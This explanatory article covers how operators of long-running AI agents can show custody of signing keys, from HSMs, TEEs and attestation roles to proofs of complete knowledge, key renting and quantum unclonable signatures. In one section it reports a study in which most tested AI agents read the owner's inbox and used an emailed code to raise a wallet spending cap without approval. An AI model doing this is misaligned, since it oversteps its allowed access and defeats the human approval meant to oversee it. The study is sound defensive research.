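# Key custody attestation for long-running AI agents: how operators can show that signing keys remain under their control

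## Signing keys, AI agents and what an operator is asked to show

An AI agent is a program built around a language model that carries out tasks by using other software, for example to run commands, call web services, make payments or publish code. Some agents work for months at a time. People and other programs act on what such an agent sends because it carries a digital signature, on the assumption that a known operator controls the secret key behind it. The operator is the person or organisation that runs the agent and answers for it. An attestation is a signed statement, which others can verify, about the state of a key, a device or a program. Key custody attestation gives those who rely on the agent's signature checkable evidence that the operator controls the key. The term has no agreed definition, and its methods come from cryptography, techniques for checking remote hardware and ordinary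 audit practice.

An operator can easily demonstrate that it has a signing key. Most of the difficulty in key custody attestation comes from also having to show that nobody else can use the key.

### Key pairs, signatures, certificates and challenges

A key pair is two matching numbers that a computer generates together. The owner publishes one of them, the public key, and keeps the other secret. The secret half is the signing key. Signing takes the signing key $sk$ and a message $m$ and yields a signature $\sigma$, which anybody can then check with the public key $pk$:

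$$\sigma = \mathrm{Sign}(sk, m), \qquad \mathrm{Verify}(pk, m, \sigma) \in \{\text{accept}, \text{reject}\}$$

The check fails if even one character of the message has changed, and the scheme is secure only as long as nobody can feasibly compute $sk$ from $pk$. Verify takes only a public key, a message and a signature as inputs, so a valid signature does not by itself show which machine ran Sign, who started it or when.

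A public key on its own is an anonymous number. A certificate is a statement, signed by an issuer the recipient already trusts, that the public key belongs to a particular firm or agent until a given date. The issuer makes its checks when it issues the certificate and normally learns nothing about what happens to the signing key afterwards.

A signature also remains valid after it is made, so someone who recorded a signed message last week can send it again today. To get a fresh signature, a recipient sends a challenge containing a nonce, a random value used only once, and asks for a signature over it. Nobody could have signed the challenge in advance, so a valid signature shows that someone able to use the signing key produced it after the challenge was sent. This is usually called proof of possession.

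### The keys in an agent deployment and where they sit

"The agent's key" can mean any of several keys. The operator's long-term key represents the firm, which uses it rarely, mainly to vouch for other keys. The agent uses its own key to sign releases, payments or requests from day to day. A session key serves a single connection or task, and its holder discards it within hours. *WIMSE Workload Credentials* (Campbell, Salowey and colleagues, 2026), a draft Internet standard for identifying running software, recommends credentials that last on the order of hours. It also recommends a fresh key for each new credential, unless hardware protects the old key well enough.

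*Agent Authenticator* (Ganesan, 2026), a design that nobody has fully built yet, divides the keys more finely. A human approver holds a long-lived key on a phone or laptop. The agent gets a separate key for each service it deals with, and if the agent runs in the cloud, each of these keys lasts for a single task. Another key, never used for the actions themselves, signs the record of what the agent did.

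The distinction matters when a key leaks. A stolen session key works for only a few hours. A thief with the agent's own key can sign as the agent until somebody notices the theft, and a thief with the operator's long-term key can vouch for agents that the operator never started.

Operators keep these keys in four main kinds of place.

| Where the key sits | Who can read the key itself | What is enough to obtain a signature |
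|---|---|---|
| A file or an environment variable | Any program with the agent's rights on that machine | A copy of the file |
| A cloud key service, which signs on request over the network | Nobody outside the provider | An account credential with permission to sign |
| A hardware security module (HSM), a device that stores keys and signs without revealing them | Nobody, if the device works as built and its settings forbid export | Access to the device's signing interface |
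| A trusted execution environment (TEE), a part of a processor that isolates a program from the machine's owner | The program inside the TEE | A request that this program accepts |

In the lower three rows, a thief can get signatures by stealing access to the key, without copying it. The operator can cut off that access, but could not recall a copied key file. Ganesan grades such differences on a scale from 0, for keys in ordinary software, to 3, for keys in a TEE that also isolates the agent's code. A service could then require level 2 and a human's approval for publishing software, without studying each vendor's hardware.

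### How agents hold credentials in practice

Most published figures cover credentials in general, and most credentials in agent software are bearer secrets (passwords, tokens and API keys that grant access to whoever presents them). A signing key is different because its owner never has to send it anywhere. The figures are still relevant to custody because developers leave signing keys in the same places as their API keys, and a bearer token often gives access to a cloud key service.

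The largest count comes from *The State of Secrets Sprawl 2026* (2026) by GitGuardian, which sells tools for finding leaked credentials. GitGuardian scans public code on GitHub using pattern matching and a machine-learning filter for false alarms. It found 28.65 million new secrets in the public code changes of 2025, 34% more than the year before. Of these, 24,008 were in configuration files for the Model Context Protocol (MCP), the common standard for connecting language models to outside tools, and 2,117 of those worked when GitGuardian tested them. The total combines API keys, passwords, tokens and private keys, with no separate figure for signing keys.

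*Private key leaks* (Ferry, Valadon and colleagues, 2026), a joint study by GitGuardian and Google, started from 945,560 distinct private keys that had leaked on GitHub and on DockerHub, a site for sharing packaged software. It compared these with Google's historical records of website certificates and matched 42,690 keys to 139,767 certificates, of which 2,622 were still valid. The other keys may have protected something else, or nothing. GitGuardian sent more than 4,000 warnings to some 600 organisations, and fewer than one in ten replied. This response is at least as relevant to custody as the leaks themselves, because it suggests that a firm can fail to notice a leaked key even after being told about it.

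For agent software, the most quoted survey is *State of MCP Server Security 2025* (Skverer, 2025), which the security company Astrix published in October 2025. An MCP server is a small program that gives a model access to one tool or service. Skverer collected 5,205 GitHub repositories, favouring popular ones, and used a language model to classify each project from its README file, the introductory page for users. About 88% of the servers needed credentials, 53% relied on static API keys or personal access tokens, and 8.5% used OAuth, a protocol that issues limited and usually short-lived tokens. These percentages are uncertain. Roughly 30% of the repositories turned out not to contain a real server. The classifier put 26.4% of servers in an "unknown" category, and Skverer concedes that it probably made errors in judging whether a server needs credentials at all. A README also describes what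 its author recommends, which may differ from what users do.

The preference for static keys has a dull cause. As Trail of Bits' *Insecure credential storage plagues MCP* (2025) explains, many of the services that people want to connect to a model do not support OAuth, so the tools ask for long-term API keys, which typically arrive through insecure configuration files. More than a year later, in August 2026, NIST's *Back to the Future* described the same habit, with agents' credentials lying unprotected in configuration files and logs. (NIST is the US National Institute of Standards and Technology.)

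All of this evidence overrepresents careless operators. A key inside an HSM never turns up in a scan of public code, so the surveys cannot be used to estimate what share of agents have well-kept keys. They do establish that a relying party (anyone who acts on a signature or an attestation) has no grounds for assuming good custody when an operator offers no evidence of it.

### Why a long run makes the question harder

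The longer a key is in use, the more likely it is to be stolen at some point. Suppose, for illustration, that a key has a 1% risk of theft each month. Over a year the risk comes to $1 - 0.99^{12}$, or about 11%. A second copy on another machine, with the same independent risk, raises it to about 21%.

A signing key can easily end up in more than one place. A nightly disk backup includes the key file, and the backup may outlive the machine. An administrator who could read the key may leave, and closing their account does not delete any copy already on a home laptop. When moving to new hardware, an operator must either copy the old key across or make a new one. Ganesan makes a new key and never copies the old one, but an operator whose customers have stored the old public key in their update software will have some reason to keep the old key.

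GitGuardian measured how far copies of secrets spread by analysing what a credential-stealing worm had taken from 6,943 machines. Each working secret appeared in about eight places on the same machine, including shell profiles, build outputs and tool caches. About 59% of the machines were automated build servers, which is where an agent that publishes software would probably run. GitGuardian also retested secrets that it had confirmed as valid in 2022, and more than 64% still worked in January 2026. Replacing them would have meant finding every build script and container image that depended on them, and many teams evidently preferred not to.

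Short-lived credentials reduce the problem but don't remove it, because the issuer of each new credential still has a long-lived key. Campbell and colleagues point out that a thief who obtains that key can create credentials for as long as others trust it.

### Who asks, and who checks

A service such as a package registry may require evidence about a key before it accepts an upload, and a customer may want the same evidence before installing the uploaded package. Auditors ask for evidence covering a period of months, on behalf of the people who will read their report. Other agents may also need evidence, since in Ganesan's design an agent may pass part of its task to a second agent only if the second agent's key comes with its own attestation. Sometimes the agent itself could use evidence about its own keys. After a move, its only information about its new surroundings comes from the agent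 runtime, the ordinary software that starts the agent and carries out its tool calls. Under Ganesan's scheme the model never has direct access to its keys, so it would also have to request the evidence.

The standard vocabulary for such exchanges comes from RFC 9334, published by the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which writes the Internet's technical standards. *Remote ATtestation procedureS (RATS) Architecture* (Birkholz, Thaler and colleagues) describes three main roles. The attester, usually a device, produces evidence, a set of signed claims about its own state. The verifier appraises that evidence against a policy, using endorsements, typically from the manufacturer, and reference values for what a healthy device should report. It then issues an attestation result. The relying party applies its own policy to that result and decides whether to go ahead.

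For a signing key in an HSM, the HSM is the attester. The operator only owns the HSM, so a letter from the operator stating that the key is safe is not evidence in this sense. Birkholz and colleagues also separate the part of the attester that takes measurements from the part being measured, because a component should not normally attest to its own state. This separation can reveal other components that must be trusted. A TPM, the security chip on many computers' circuit boards, takes no measurements, so anyone who relies on its reports also relies on the component that supplies its values.

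One party may hold several roles at once, which can undermine evidence of custody. If an operator runs the verifier for its own devices and gives customers only the result, the customers are still taking the operator's word. The risk depends largely on the route the evidence takes. In the "passport" arrangement, the attester obtains a result from a verifier and presents it to relying parties. In the "background check" arrangement, the relying party receives the evidence and passes it to a verifier that it can choose itself.

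### Standards work in late 2026

RFC 9334 defines the roles but leaves the content of the claims open. The IETF's WIMSE (Workload Identity in Multi System Environments) group is working on the credentials themselves. A workload is any running piece of software, including an agent. The draft by Campbell and colleagues, dated 30 October 2026, defines a token and a certificate that each tie a public key to a workload's name. Whoever presents either one must also prove possession of the matching private key. The draft requires the private key to stay private but does not mandate a particular way of protecting it. A verifier therefore must not infer from the credential alone that a key cannot leave its hardware, and anyone who needs to know this has to obtain further evidence.

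In the United States, NIST's National Cybersecurity Center of Excellence (NCCoE) is doing this work. Booth, Fisher and colleagues (2026) asked the public how agents' keys should be issued, renewed and revoked in *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, the project's concept paper of February 2026. They left external agents from untrusted sources out of the first phase, which is unfortunate here because a customer assessing another firm's agent is dealing with just such an agent. According to FedScoop's *The zero-trust controls federal agencies need for autonomous AI*, in September the centre outlined a demonstration with agents in a software development and deployment setting. Ten design tenets followed in October. As Biometric Update's *NIST sets 10 principles for AI agent identity and authorization* reports, NIST acknowledges that current standards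 do not fully meet all of them, and the practice guide that will conclude the project has not yet appeared.

Neither effort has yet produced a common format for attesting custody of a signing key. An operator who wants to show custody has to combine evidence from different sources, such as a hardware maker's evidence in its own format and an auditor's report.

### A key made in January and copied in August

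For example, a firm might have an agent that builds and signs releases of a program its customers install. The firm generates the signing key in January and publishes the public key. In May it moves the agent from its own server to a rented cloud, where the agent keeps signing with the same key. In August somebody copies the key. The firm's own copy still works, so nobody notices. In September a customer downloads a new release and the signature verifies, as it would if the person who copied the key had signed it.

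That customer can tell from the signature that someone able to use the January key signed exactly this file. If the customer sends the firm a challenge, the firm will answer correctly, as it would have in July. A certificate from January reflects what an issuer checked that month, and hardware evidence collected during the move describes the rented machine as it was in May.

How much more there is to learn depends on where the key was stored. If it was in a file, copying it took seconds and left the original untouched. If it was in an HSM that worked as designed, the August theft could not have happened in that form, and the thief could only have stolen access to the key. The customer would also want to know whether anyone could have spotted a release that the firm never made.

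Releases signed before August are also in doubt. The signer chooses the date inside a signed file, so the thief can sign an altered release in September and date it June. A customer who kept a copy from June can compare the two, but one who first downloads "the June release" in September cannot tell from the signature whether it is the original or the altered version.

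## Possessing a key, controlling it alone and controlling it freely

After the August theft, the firm in the example can still truthfully say that it controls its signing key, because it can sign anything it likes. But a customer who asks about control probably wants to hear that nobody else can sign, and someone else might want to know whether an outside party can veto what the firm signs. "Control" can mean any of these, so it helps to separate three claims. *Possession* means that the operator can use the key. *Exclusive control* means that nobody else can. *Free control* means that nobody else sets conditions on the operator's use.

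Any one of these three claims can be true without the other two. People probably treat them as one because all three are usually true for a key file on one well-guarded computer.

| Situation | The operator can use the key | Nobody else can | Nobody else sets conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| The January key file, after somebody copied it in August | Yes | No | Yes |
| A key in a TEE that signs only releases an investor has approved | Yes | Yes | No |
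| A key in a TEE that signs nothing until March, under a lender's rule | No | Yes | No |
| A key in a TEE that signs releases for the operator and payments for a renter | Yes | No | No |
| A key file whose only copy a thief took before wiping the operator's disk | No | No | Yes |

The last row is a technicality, since freedom to use a key is useless to an operator who no longer has it. The TEE arrangements are all feasible with existing hardware. With the investor's veto, for instance, a program in the TEE checks for the investor's approval before it signs. Neither the investor nor a thief can sign anything, but the firm cannot ship an urgent security fix while the investor is unavailable.

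### What an ordinary proof of knowledge shows

Cryptography handles possession well. The usual tool is a proof of knowledge, an exchange in which a prover convinces a verifier that it knows a secret, preferably without revealing it. In the best-known example, Schnorr's protocol, the public key is $pk = g^{sk}$, where $g$ is a published element of a group in which nobody can feasibly work back to the exponent. The prover picks a random number $k$ and sends $a = g^k$. The verifier replies with a random challenge $c$. The prover then sends $s = k + c \cdot sk$, and the verifier accepts if

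$$g^s = a \cdot pk^c$$

The random $k$ masks the key, so a single run gives the verifier no help in finding it.

To see why a correct answer demonstrates knowledge, imagine winding the prover back to the moment after it sent $a$ and giving it a different challenge $c'$. It would answer $s' = k + c' \cdot sk$. Subtracting the two answers removes $k$ and leaves the key:

$$sk = \frac{s - s'}{c - c'}$$

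(The arithmetic is modulo the size of the group.) So a prover that reliably answers challenges must contain enough information to compute the key. The formal definition turns this thought experiment into a requirement. There has to be a procedure, called the extractor $E$, that gets the key out of any prover $P^*$ about as often as $P^*$ convinces the verifier $V$:

$$\Pr[E^{P^*} \text{ outputs } sk] + \mathrm{negl}(\lambda) > \Pr[V \text{ accepts } P^*]$$

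Here $\mathrm{negl}(\lambda)$ is an error that becomes vanishingly small as the security parameter $\lambda$, roughly the key length, grows.

According to *Complete Knowledge*, by Kelkar, Babel and colleagues, the weakness is that $P^*$ stands for everything the verifier interacts with, so the extractor can rewind all of it, including parts that belong to someone else. In the paper's main example, Alice keeps her voting key in a TEE whose program will sign a ballot only if it is for Bob, but lets her use the key for anything else, such as moving her own cryptocurrency. Together, Alice and the TEE can pass any proof of knowledge, yet nobody can use the key to vote against Bob.

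Several parties that each hold a piece of a key can also pass the challenge by using multi-party computation (MPC), which computes a joint result without revealing any party's inputs to the others. The extractor succeeds because it has access to all the machines at once, although none of their owners could sign alone. Kelkar and colleagues call such keys encumbered, meaning that the apparent owner can use them only under conditions that hardware or other parties enforce.

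Alice encumbers her own key because she is selling the restriction. Mallory, a briber, can pay her for the vote without trusting her, and Alice keeps her cryptocurrency because Mallory never learns the key.

### Complete knowledge

In an ordinary proof of knowledge, extraction happens only on paper, because nobody gets to wind back a real prover. Kelkar and colleagues propose to make the extractor a physical thing, an eavesdropper on an actual cable. A proof of complete knowledge works like this:

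1. The prover needs a particular piece of local hardware, the resource, and cannot finish the proof without it.
2. The resource accepts only unencrypted input.
3. To finish, the prover must send the resource her key, or data from which anyone could compute the key.
4. The verifier checks a result that only the resource could have produced (or produced in time).

If Alice's key is in a TEE that hides it from her, the TEE must either send the key over the cable, where Alice can read it, or leave the proof unfinished. Formally, the verifier's chance of accepting may exceed the eavesdropper's chance of obtaining the key by at most a negligible amount. The eavesdropper cannot rewind the exchange and must obtain the key from what passes along the cable.

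Sending the key to the verifier doesn't prove that any one person has the whole key. If the connection is encrypted, two people with half the key each could jointly compute the encrypted message without either seeing the whole key. The same problem arises if the verifier's own software runs inside a TEE.

The simpler of the two constructions uses a TEE as the resource. A short public program takes a key pair as input, checks that the halves match and outputs a statement that it received the private half. The TEE signs this statement along with the program's identity, so a verifier who trusts the manufacturer knows that the key arrived as plain input. This assumes that nobody can run one TEE inside another. Otherwise an outer TEE could pass the key to the inner one without any outsider being able to read it. A fixed number of layers is acceptable, because the verifier can require the deepest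 one. The construction also assumes that the TEE's attestations are genuine. Researchers have broken Intel's SGX, the TEE in this design, several times, and anyone who can forge its attestations can forge these proofs.

The other construction relies on the speed of Bitcoin mining chips instead of trust in a TEE. These chips are built to compute hashes. The best miner of 2022 computes about 154 trillion a second, compared with 72 million for a fast processor running a TEE. The chips also accept only unencrypted input.

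The prover first sends the Schnorr value $a$, and the verifier returns a random number $r$. The prover then prepares a block of data $B$, part of which is hashed with $r$ to give the challenge $c$, while another part holds the answer $s$. The chip looks for a number $\nu$ that makes the hash of $B$ and $\nu$ small enough:

$$H(B \,\|\, \nu) < 2^{\ell}/d$$

where $\ell$ is the length of the hash in bits and $d$ sets the difficulty. The protocol permits only a limited range of $\nu$ for each block, so most blocks yield no solution. The prover has to keep sending new blocks to the chip, each with a new $c$ and $s$ for the same $a$. Any two of them are enough to compute $sk$ with the subtraction shown earlier, and they all travel over the cable in the clear. The verifier sees only the one that worked, so it doesn't learn the key. A TEE that wanted to keep the key hidden would have to do the hashing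 itself, and it would miss the deadline.

Kelkar and colleagues tried this with an obsolete Bitcoin miner that cost about $100. The prover gets 12 rounds of 12 seconds and must solve more than six of them. The chip tries every permitted value for one challenge in 0.08 seconds, so a full round can involve well over a hundred challenges. By their formula, the chip solves a given round about 89% of the time and a network of 10,000 fast processors about 11%. Over all 12 rounds, the chip succeeds more than 99.9% of the time and the processors less than once in 10,000 attempts. With the 2022 miner, eight rounds of five seconds bring both error rates below one in a million.

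The verifier was a program on the Ethereum blockchain, where checking one proof would have cost about $118 at the October 2023 prices they quote. They also built an Android app into which the user types the key. They recommend the app only where a failure would do limited harm, because it depends on the phone's operating system, and one phone model has reportedly passed Android's integrity check with a faulty key store.

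Both versions have limits that matter for custody. Attackers can divide the mining puzzle among many machines, so the guarantee holds only if they use no more than an assumed number. A successful proof also shows only that somebody who can listen to the resource can read the key. If the firm ran the proof on the cloud machine it rented in May, that person might be the cloud provider. Someone who can read the key also may not have done so. If Mallory could tell whether Alice had read it, he could pay her only if she had not, and the key would stay encumbered in practice.

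The firm's January key, an ordinary file, would easily pass a test of complete knowledge. The thief's copy would pass too, so complete knowledge is not evidence of exclusive control. Proofs of complete knowledge also never expire, because nobody can undo the exposure of a key, and Kelkar and colleagues keep a permanent public register of keys that have passed. That permanence is useful in an election, but for an operator who wants to be the only one able to sign, a pass means that the key has been readable outside protective hardware at least once.

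### Renting out a key

*Liquefaction* (Austgen, Fábrega and colleagues, 2024) demonstrates the threat that complete knowledge is meant to counter, with a working wallet that lets people rent out, share or pool control of a cryptocurrency key. The wallet runs on Oasis Sapphire, a blockchain whose computers do all their processing inside TEEs. The wallet program generates the key and shows it to no user. For every request, it evaluates a policy $\Gamma(P, m, st)$, which returns 1 if person $P$ may have message $m$ signed in the current state $st$, and 0 otherwise. Each asset has one controller until a fixed date, and the key's original owner cannot take back a rental early.

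The main difficulty was stopping owners from having the wallet sign a transfer in advance, selling the asset, and then submitting the old transfer. The wallet therefore signs only the next transaction in the account's sequence, then waits for proof that Ethereum has recorded it. The wait averaged 49 seconds when the wallet accepted the newest block, and more than 17 minutes when it waited until the block was final. Each step on Oasis cost less than six US cents.

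From the outside, all this looks like an ordinary address producing ordinary signatures. A change of control happens inside the TEE and leaves no direct trace on the public blockchain.

Austgen and colleagues also tested the idea on a real credential. The blockchain company Flashbots had given its employees soulbound tokens, digital badges that cannot move to another address and should therefore identify one person. For the test, Flashbots issued a badge to an address whose key was inside a wallet program. That program could not sign, but it could pass the key to any later program, including one that rented out the badge. The researchers instead released the key to a real employee. Because nobody rented the badge and Flashbots knew about the test, it is weaker evidence than a successful deception would have been. Still, an issuer who didn't know could not have detected the arrangement from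 the address itself. The researchers also treated the TEE as perfect and ignored clues such as the timing of network traffic, so the arrangement is "unseen" only to someone who looks at just the blockchain and the signatures.

The wallet handles three standard Ethereum message formats, but a TEE could apply the same kind of policy to software releases. A firm could sell an advertiser the right to sign one release a month. Customers would still see valid signatures, nobody would have copied the key, and the firm would answer every challenge correctly.

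### Keys that a person cannot hand to an agent

*I-HITL* (Breckenridge, Vilardell and colleagues, 2026) requires an unreadable key, which is a problem under complete knowledge. The title stands for "inalienable human-in-the-loop", and the aim is to let a service verify that a human, rather than the agent, approved an action such as raising the agent's spending limit. The human approves on a separate device, which signs the approval. If the device's key were readable, a person who found this tedious might copy it to the agent and let the agent approve its own requests, and the signatures would look the same.

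To rule this out, the device must attest that it generated the key itself and that its owner cannot extract it. On Ledger hardware wallets, most applications sign with keys derived from a recovery seed, which the owner keeps to rebuild the wallet elsewhere. The owner could import that seed into software that the agent controls, so these keys fail the stricter test. The device also holds a key that never leaves its secure chip. That key could pass, but someone would first have to write an app for the purpose.

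Breckenridge and colleagues call a key that its user cannot extract "encumbered", citing Kelkar and colleagues for the term. Elections and approval devices need opposite properties, which explains the difference between the works. A dispute between rival schools is unlikely, since Ari Juels of Cornell Tech co-authored all three.

### Why nobody can show both properties for one key

No key can be both non-exportable and the subject of a sound proof of complete knowledge, so no honest evidence could show both. This is an inference from these works, none of which states it in full. A sound proof of complete knowledge means that someone outside the protective hardware can read the key, but nobody outside can read a non-exportable key, because its device is built never to release it in usable form.

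An operator cannot prove complete knowledge of a key while also proving that a device alone holds it. Austgen and colleagues state that once a user has seen a key, nobody can prove that a TEE alone holds it. Conversely, a device that never releases a key cannot be used to prove complete knowledge, because that proof involves sending the key over a readable cable. Proving the two properties in sequence doesn't help either. An operator who proves complete knowledge and then moves the key into an HSM can show at most that the HSM will not release *its* copy. If the key starts out non-exportable and is exported later, the device is no longer its only holder.

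Free control and exclusive control are compatible. An HSM that signs whatever its operator submits, and nothing from anyone else, provides both without the operator ever reading the key. The difficulty is showing that the operator's control is free. Even if the HSM can attest that it will sign anything for whoever logs in with a certain second key, a relying party still has to ask whether somebody has encumbered that second key.

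Austgen and colleagues noticed this about their own wallet: users can rent out their rights in it by encumbering the keys they log in with, and the wallet cannot detect it. They propose requiring a proof of complete knowledge for the login key. But the operator then faces the same choice about the login key as about the signing key, because if the owner can read the login key, a thief can copy it and use the copy to obtain signatures from the HSM.

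Breckenridge and colleagues stop the regress by requiring a physical act, such as pressing a button or presenting a fingerprint, which they assume an agent cannot perform. This works for occasional approvals, but an agent that signs hundreds of requests overnight cannot wait for a person to approve each one.

### Which claim a relying party needs

An operator therefore has to know what worries its relying parties before it chooses how to keep the key. Customers who install signed software mostly need the firm to have exclusive control, because the main danger to them is a release that the firm never made. For them a non-exportable key is far better than a readable one, and an investor's veto matters only if it delays an urgent fix. They also need the firm to keep possession of the key, because if their update software accepts only the January key and the firm loses it, the firm can no longer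 send them fixes that the software will install.

Free control matters when a signature is valuable because the signer is independent, as in voting. It also matters for an agent that tests competing products and signs the scores, since one manufacturer could pay to have the key locked so that it never signs a bad score for that manufacturer's products. A buyer relying on those scores would have reason to ask for proof of complete knowledge, and might accept a higher risk of key theft to get it.

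Some relying parties don't want the key's holder to control it freely. A lender that funds an agent's wallet may insist on a spending limit that the operator cannot lift, and encumbrance is a good way to provide one. A service that requires a human's approval needs a key that the human cannot give away.

Complete knowledge can also help a relying party check whether the same party holds two keys, such as the one that signs an agent's releases and the one that receives its payments. Kelkar and colleagues ask for a single proof of complete knowledge over both keys, which shows that one party can read both. An ordinary joint proof doesn't show this, because two separate holders could produce it by MPC without revealing their keys to each other.

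### Operators who don't know and operators who hide it

An operator can sincerely but wrongly believe that it alone controls a key, as the firm in August did. The agent itself can be the one that gains access. Breckenridge and colleagues gave ten AI models a Circle wallet, a cryptocurrency account for agents, with a daily spending cap that the owner could raise only by entering a code sent by email. The agents could read the owner's inbox and had to pay invoices that exceeded the cap. In 20 runs per model, nine of the ten models fetched the code and raised the cap at least once. Only Claude Opus 5.5 never tried. Whenever an agent raised the cap, the wallet service received a valid code even though the owner had not approved the change.

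By contrast, an operator who has rented out the key or given a partner a copy already knows the truth and will pick the evidence that looks best. Breckenridge and colleagues make a similar distinction. They accept an extractable key from an honest person as long as the device attests that it generated the key, but they require a non-extractable key from anyone who may be trying to delegate.

The honest case is too generous for custody because it assumes that nobody else obtains an honest person's key. The firm in August was honest, and somebody copied its key anyway.

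Neither a non-exportable key nor a proof of complete knowledge is enough against a dishonest operator. The owner of a non-exportable key can still lend someone the device or the login. Breckenridge and colleagues concede that only a biometric check at every approval would prevent a person from handing over an enrolled device. A proof of complete knowledge discourages renting, because a renter has little reason to pay for a key that the owner can read and secretly use, and an owner will hesitate to expose a key that also controls their money. But partners who trust each other can still share a copy of the key, and either of them could produce the proof.

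The distinction also affects whether a relying party can trust the operator's records. An operator acting in good faith can compare its records with the signatures in circulation and has good reason to replace a stolen key, though it may be slow to do so, as the few replies to GitGuardian's warnings suggest. An operator that is hiding a deal will produce whatever records suit it, so the relying party needs evidence from a device or witness that the operator cannot influence.

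## Why no signature can show that a key has not been copied

An honest operator needs outside evidence just as much as a dishonest one does, because nothing it signs can reveal whether a copy of its key exists somewhere else. The argument for this rests on four premises:

1. A signing key is an ordinary string of bits.
2. Copying the string changes nothing in the original.
3. The verifier sees only what the operator sends.
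4. Nobody uses the copy while the verifier is watching.

Copying a key from ordinary digital storage leaves no trace in the key itself. Bozzio, Crépeau and colleagues (2025) point out in *Quantum cryptography beyond key distribution* that anyone can read a classical bit without disturbing it, and can therefore copy it any number of times. The computer may log that somebody opened the file, but a capable thief can edit the log.

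Now imagine two worlds. In one, the operator is the only holder of the key. In the other, a thief has it too and keeps quiet. The verifier may ask anything it likes, for as long as it likes. In both worlds the operator's software computes its replies from the key, the questions so far and its own random choices, so any given exchange is exactly as likely in one world as in the other. The verifier's verdict depends only on that exchange and perhaps on some coin flips of its own. It follows that

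$$\Pr[V \text{ accepts} \mid \text{sole holder}] = \Pr[V \text{ accepts} \mid \text{silent copy}]$$

A test that passes 99% of honest operators who hold the only copy of their key also passes 99% of operators whose key a thief has copied. Giving the verifier more computing power doesn't help. It also doesn't matter whether the operator knows about the copy, since an operator who knows can keep running the same software.

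Schnorr's protocol can show that a prover knows the key because the prover's answers depend on knowing it. Those answers don't depend on whether anybody else knows the key, so they can't show that it hasn't been copied.

Suppose again that the firm's January key has a 1% chance of being stolen each month. After eight months, a customer should put the probability that a thief has a copy at about 8%. If the customer then sends a thousand challenges and the firm answers them all correctly, the probability is still about 8%, because the firm was equally likely to give those answers whether or not a thief had a copy.

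The firm also can't prove that it deleted its own copies. It may well have wiped the key from the old server when it moved the agent in May, but it could sign a statement saying so even if the file were still there.

### How each defence gets around the argument

The conclusion follows from the premises, so any method of showing exclusive control has to make one of them false.

A hardware security module (HSM) can sign a report about the operator's key with its own attestation key, which the operator cannot use, so the verifier no longer depends on the operator's messages alone. If the HSM works as built, it also prevents anyone from copying the operator's key. But the attestation key is a string of bits too, and no report the HSM signs can show that nobody has copied the attestation key. The relying party therefore trusts the manufacturer on this point instead of the operator.

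Opening a tamper-evident device might break a seal or erase its memory, which leaves evidence on the device but not in the key. This evidence helps only if the thief opened the case and somebody inspects the device. A thief who extracts the key through a software flaw leaves the seal intact.

Monitoring can detect a copied key only after the thief uses it. If every release has to appear in a public log, the firm can look for releases that it never made.

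Software alone cannot solve this problem. In *Query-Limited RAM Programs and their Applications*, Liu, Raizes and colleagues (2026) note a closely related limit: with classical computers, nobody can hand out a program that works exactly once unless trusted hardware enforces it, because a user could copy the program before running it. Their own work belongs to a line of research that drops the basic assumption that a key is made of ordinary bits.

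### Signing keys made of quantum states

A qubit, the quantum counterpart of a bit, can be in a mixture of 0 and 1, written $\alpha|0\rangle + \beta|1\rangle$. The no-cloning theorem rules out a machine that perfectly copies an unknown qubit. To see why, suppose that a machine copies $|0\rangle$ and $|1\rangle$ correctly. Quantum operations are linear, so given the mixture it must produce

$$\alpha|0\rangle|0\rangle + \beta|1\rangle|1\rangle$$

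Two real copies would be $(\alpha|0\rangle + \beta|1\rangle)(\alpha|0\rangle + \beta|1\rangle)$, which also contains terms in $|0\rangle|1\rangle$ and $|1\rangle|0\rangle$. The two expressions agree only if $\alpha$ or $\beta$ is zero, in which case the qubit is an ordinary bit.

The no-cloning theorem only rules out copying *unknown* quantum states. Someone who knows how to prepare a particular state can prepare it twice, so it matters who makes the key.

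Ben-David and Sattath were the first to define tokenized signature schemes, in which a trusted party prepares a quantum signing key along with an ordinary public key. The holder can sign one message of their choice. Signing measures the quantum key, which destroys it, and no feasible computation yields two valid signatures under the same public key. The signatures are ordinary data, so customers can check them on ordinary computers. But customers have to trust whoever prepared the quantum key not to have made a second one.

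One-shot signatures, an idea of Amos, Georgiou, Kiayias and Zhandry, remove that trusted party. Even the person who generates the key cannot sign two messages with it. Shmueli and Zhandry (2025), in *Unclonable Cryptography in Linear Quantum Memory*, describe a construction that starts from a public function $H$, which sends many inputs to each output. The signer prepares all possible inputs at once in superposition, computes $H$ and measures the result, $y$. What remains is a superposition of only those inputs that lead to $y$. The signer re-encodes it as a superposition of the vectors in a set $S_y$:

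$$pk = y, \qquad |sk\rangle = \sum_{\mathbf{u} \in S_y} |\mathbf{u}\rangle$$

A signature is any vector in $S_y$ that begins with the message. In the simpler version of the signing method, the signer measures the first bit and, if it is wrong, repairs the state and tries again. This takes two attempts on average. The signer then does the same for each remaining bit of the message, and at the end only one vector is left. Two different signatures would reveal two inputs with the same output under $H$, and finding such a pair is infeasible even for the signer.

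An agent that publishes releases for months needs more than one signature. Morimae, Poremba and Yamakawa (2023), in *Revocable Quantum Digital Signatures*, explain how a chain of one-time keys can provide them, a technique also from Amos and colleagues. Before each release, the agent makes a new key pair and uses the old key to sign the release together with the new public key. Each signature includes all the earlier ones, and the customer checks the chain from the January public key onwards. If every link is a one-shot key, the chain cannot fork. If a thief borrowed the key in August, signed one bad release and left the next key in its place, the firm's September signature would have to include the bad release, where anybody could see it.

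Another approach is to build a key that can sign many messages but cannot be split into two working keys. Such a scheme is secure if an attacker who tries to turn one key into two ends up with at most one that can sign a randomly chosen message. In 2022 Liu, Liu, Qian and Zhandry built one with keys and signatures that do not grow with use. Their scheme relies on a very strong assumption, indistinguishability obfuscation, which says that a program can be scrambled so well that nobody can tell which of two equivalent programs it came from.

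With an unsplittable key, an ordinary challenge would be evidence of exclusive control, because signing a fresh random message would show that the firm held the only working key at that moment. A thief could still take the key, but the firm would find out when it couldn't sign its next release. The guarantee wouldn't stop a thief from getting signatures out of the firm's own machine, or an operator from lending the key to a partner between challenges.

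Morimae and colleagues mainly study revocable keys, whose holder can prove that they have deleted them. In their example, Alice goes on leave and lets Bob sign for her. If she gives him a classical key, he can keep it or sell it after she returns. With a quantum key, he can later make a measurement that destroys the key and produces an ordinary string, called the deletion certificate. Once the certificate passes Alice's check, Bob can no longer sign. A firm running an agent could use this method to verify that a cloud provider had given up the agent's key at the end of a contract.

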